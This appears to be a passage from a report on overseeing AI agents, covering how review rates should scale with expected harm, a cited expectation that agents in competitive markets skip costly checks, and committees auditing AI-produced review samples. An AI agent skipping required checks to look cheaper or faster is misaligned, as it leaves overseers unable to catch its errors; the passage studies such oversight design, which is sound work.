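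The amount of checking worth doing depends on the harm it prevents. Darapaneni and colleagues model an organisation that reviews some of an agent's actions and lets the rest through, where unreviewed errors lead to further errors. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the organisation should review roughly one action in five. If the harm is 80% of the cost, it should review more than nine in ten. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

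Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a competitive market to skip expensive checks to offer lower prices or faster results. They want rules that make some checks compulsory, such as those on financial transactions and health data.

A committee that cannot read 180 findings will probably hand the sample to staff or to another AI system. The committee can check their report in the same way, by reading a few of the sampled findings itself.
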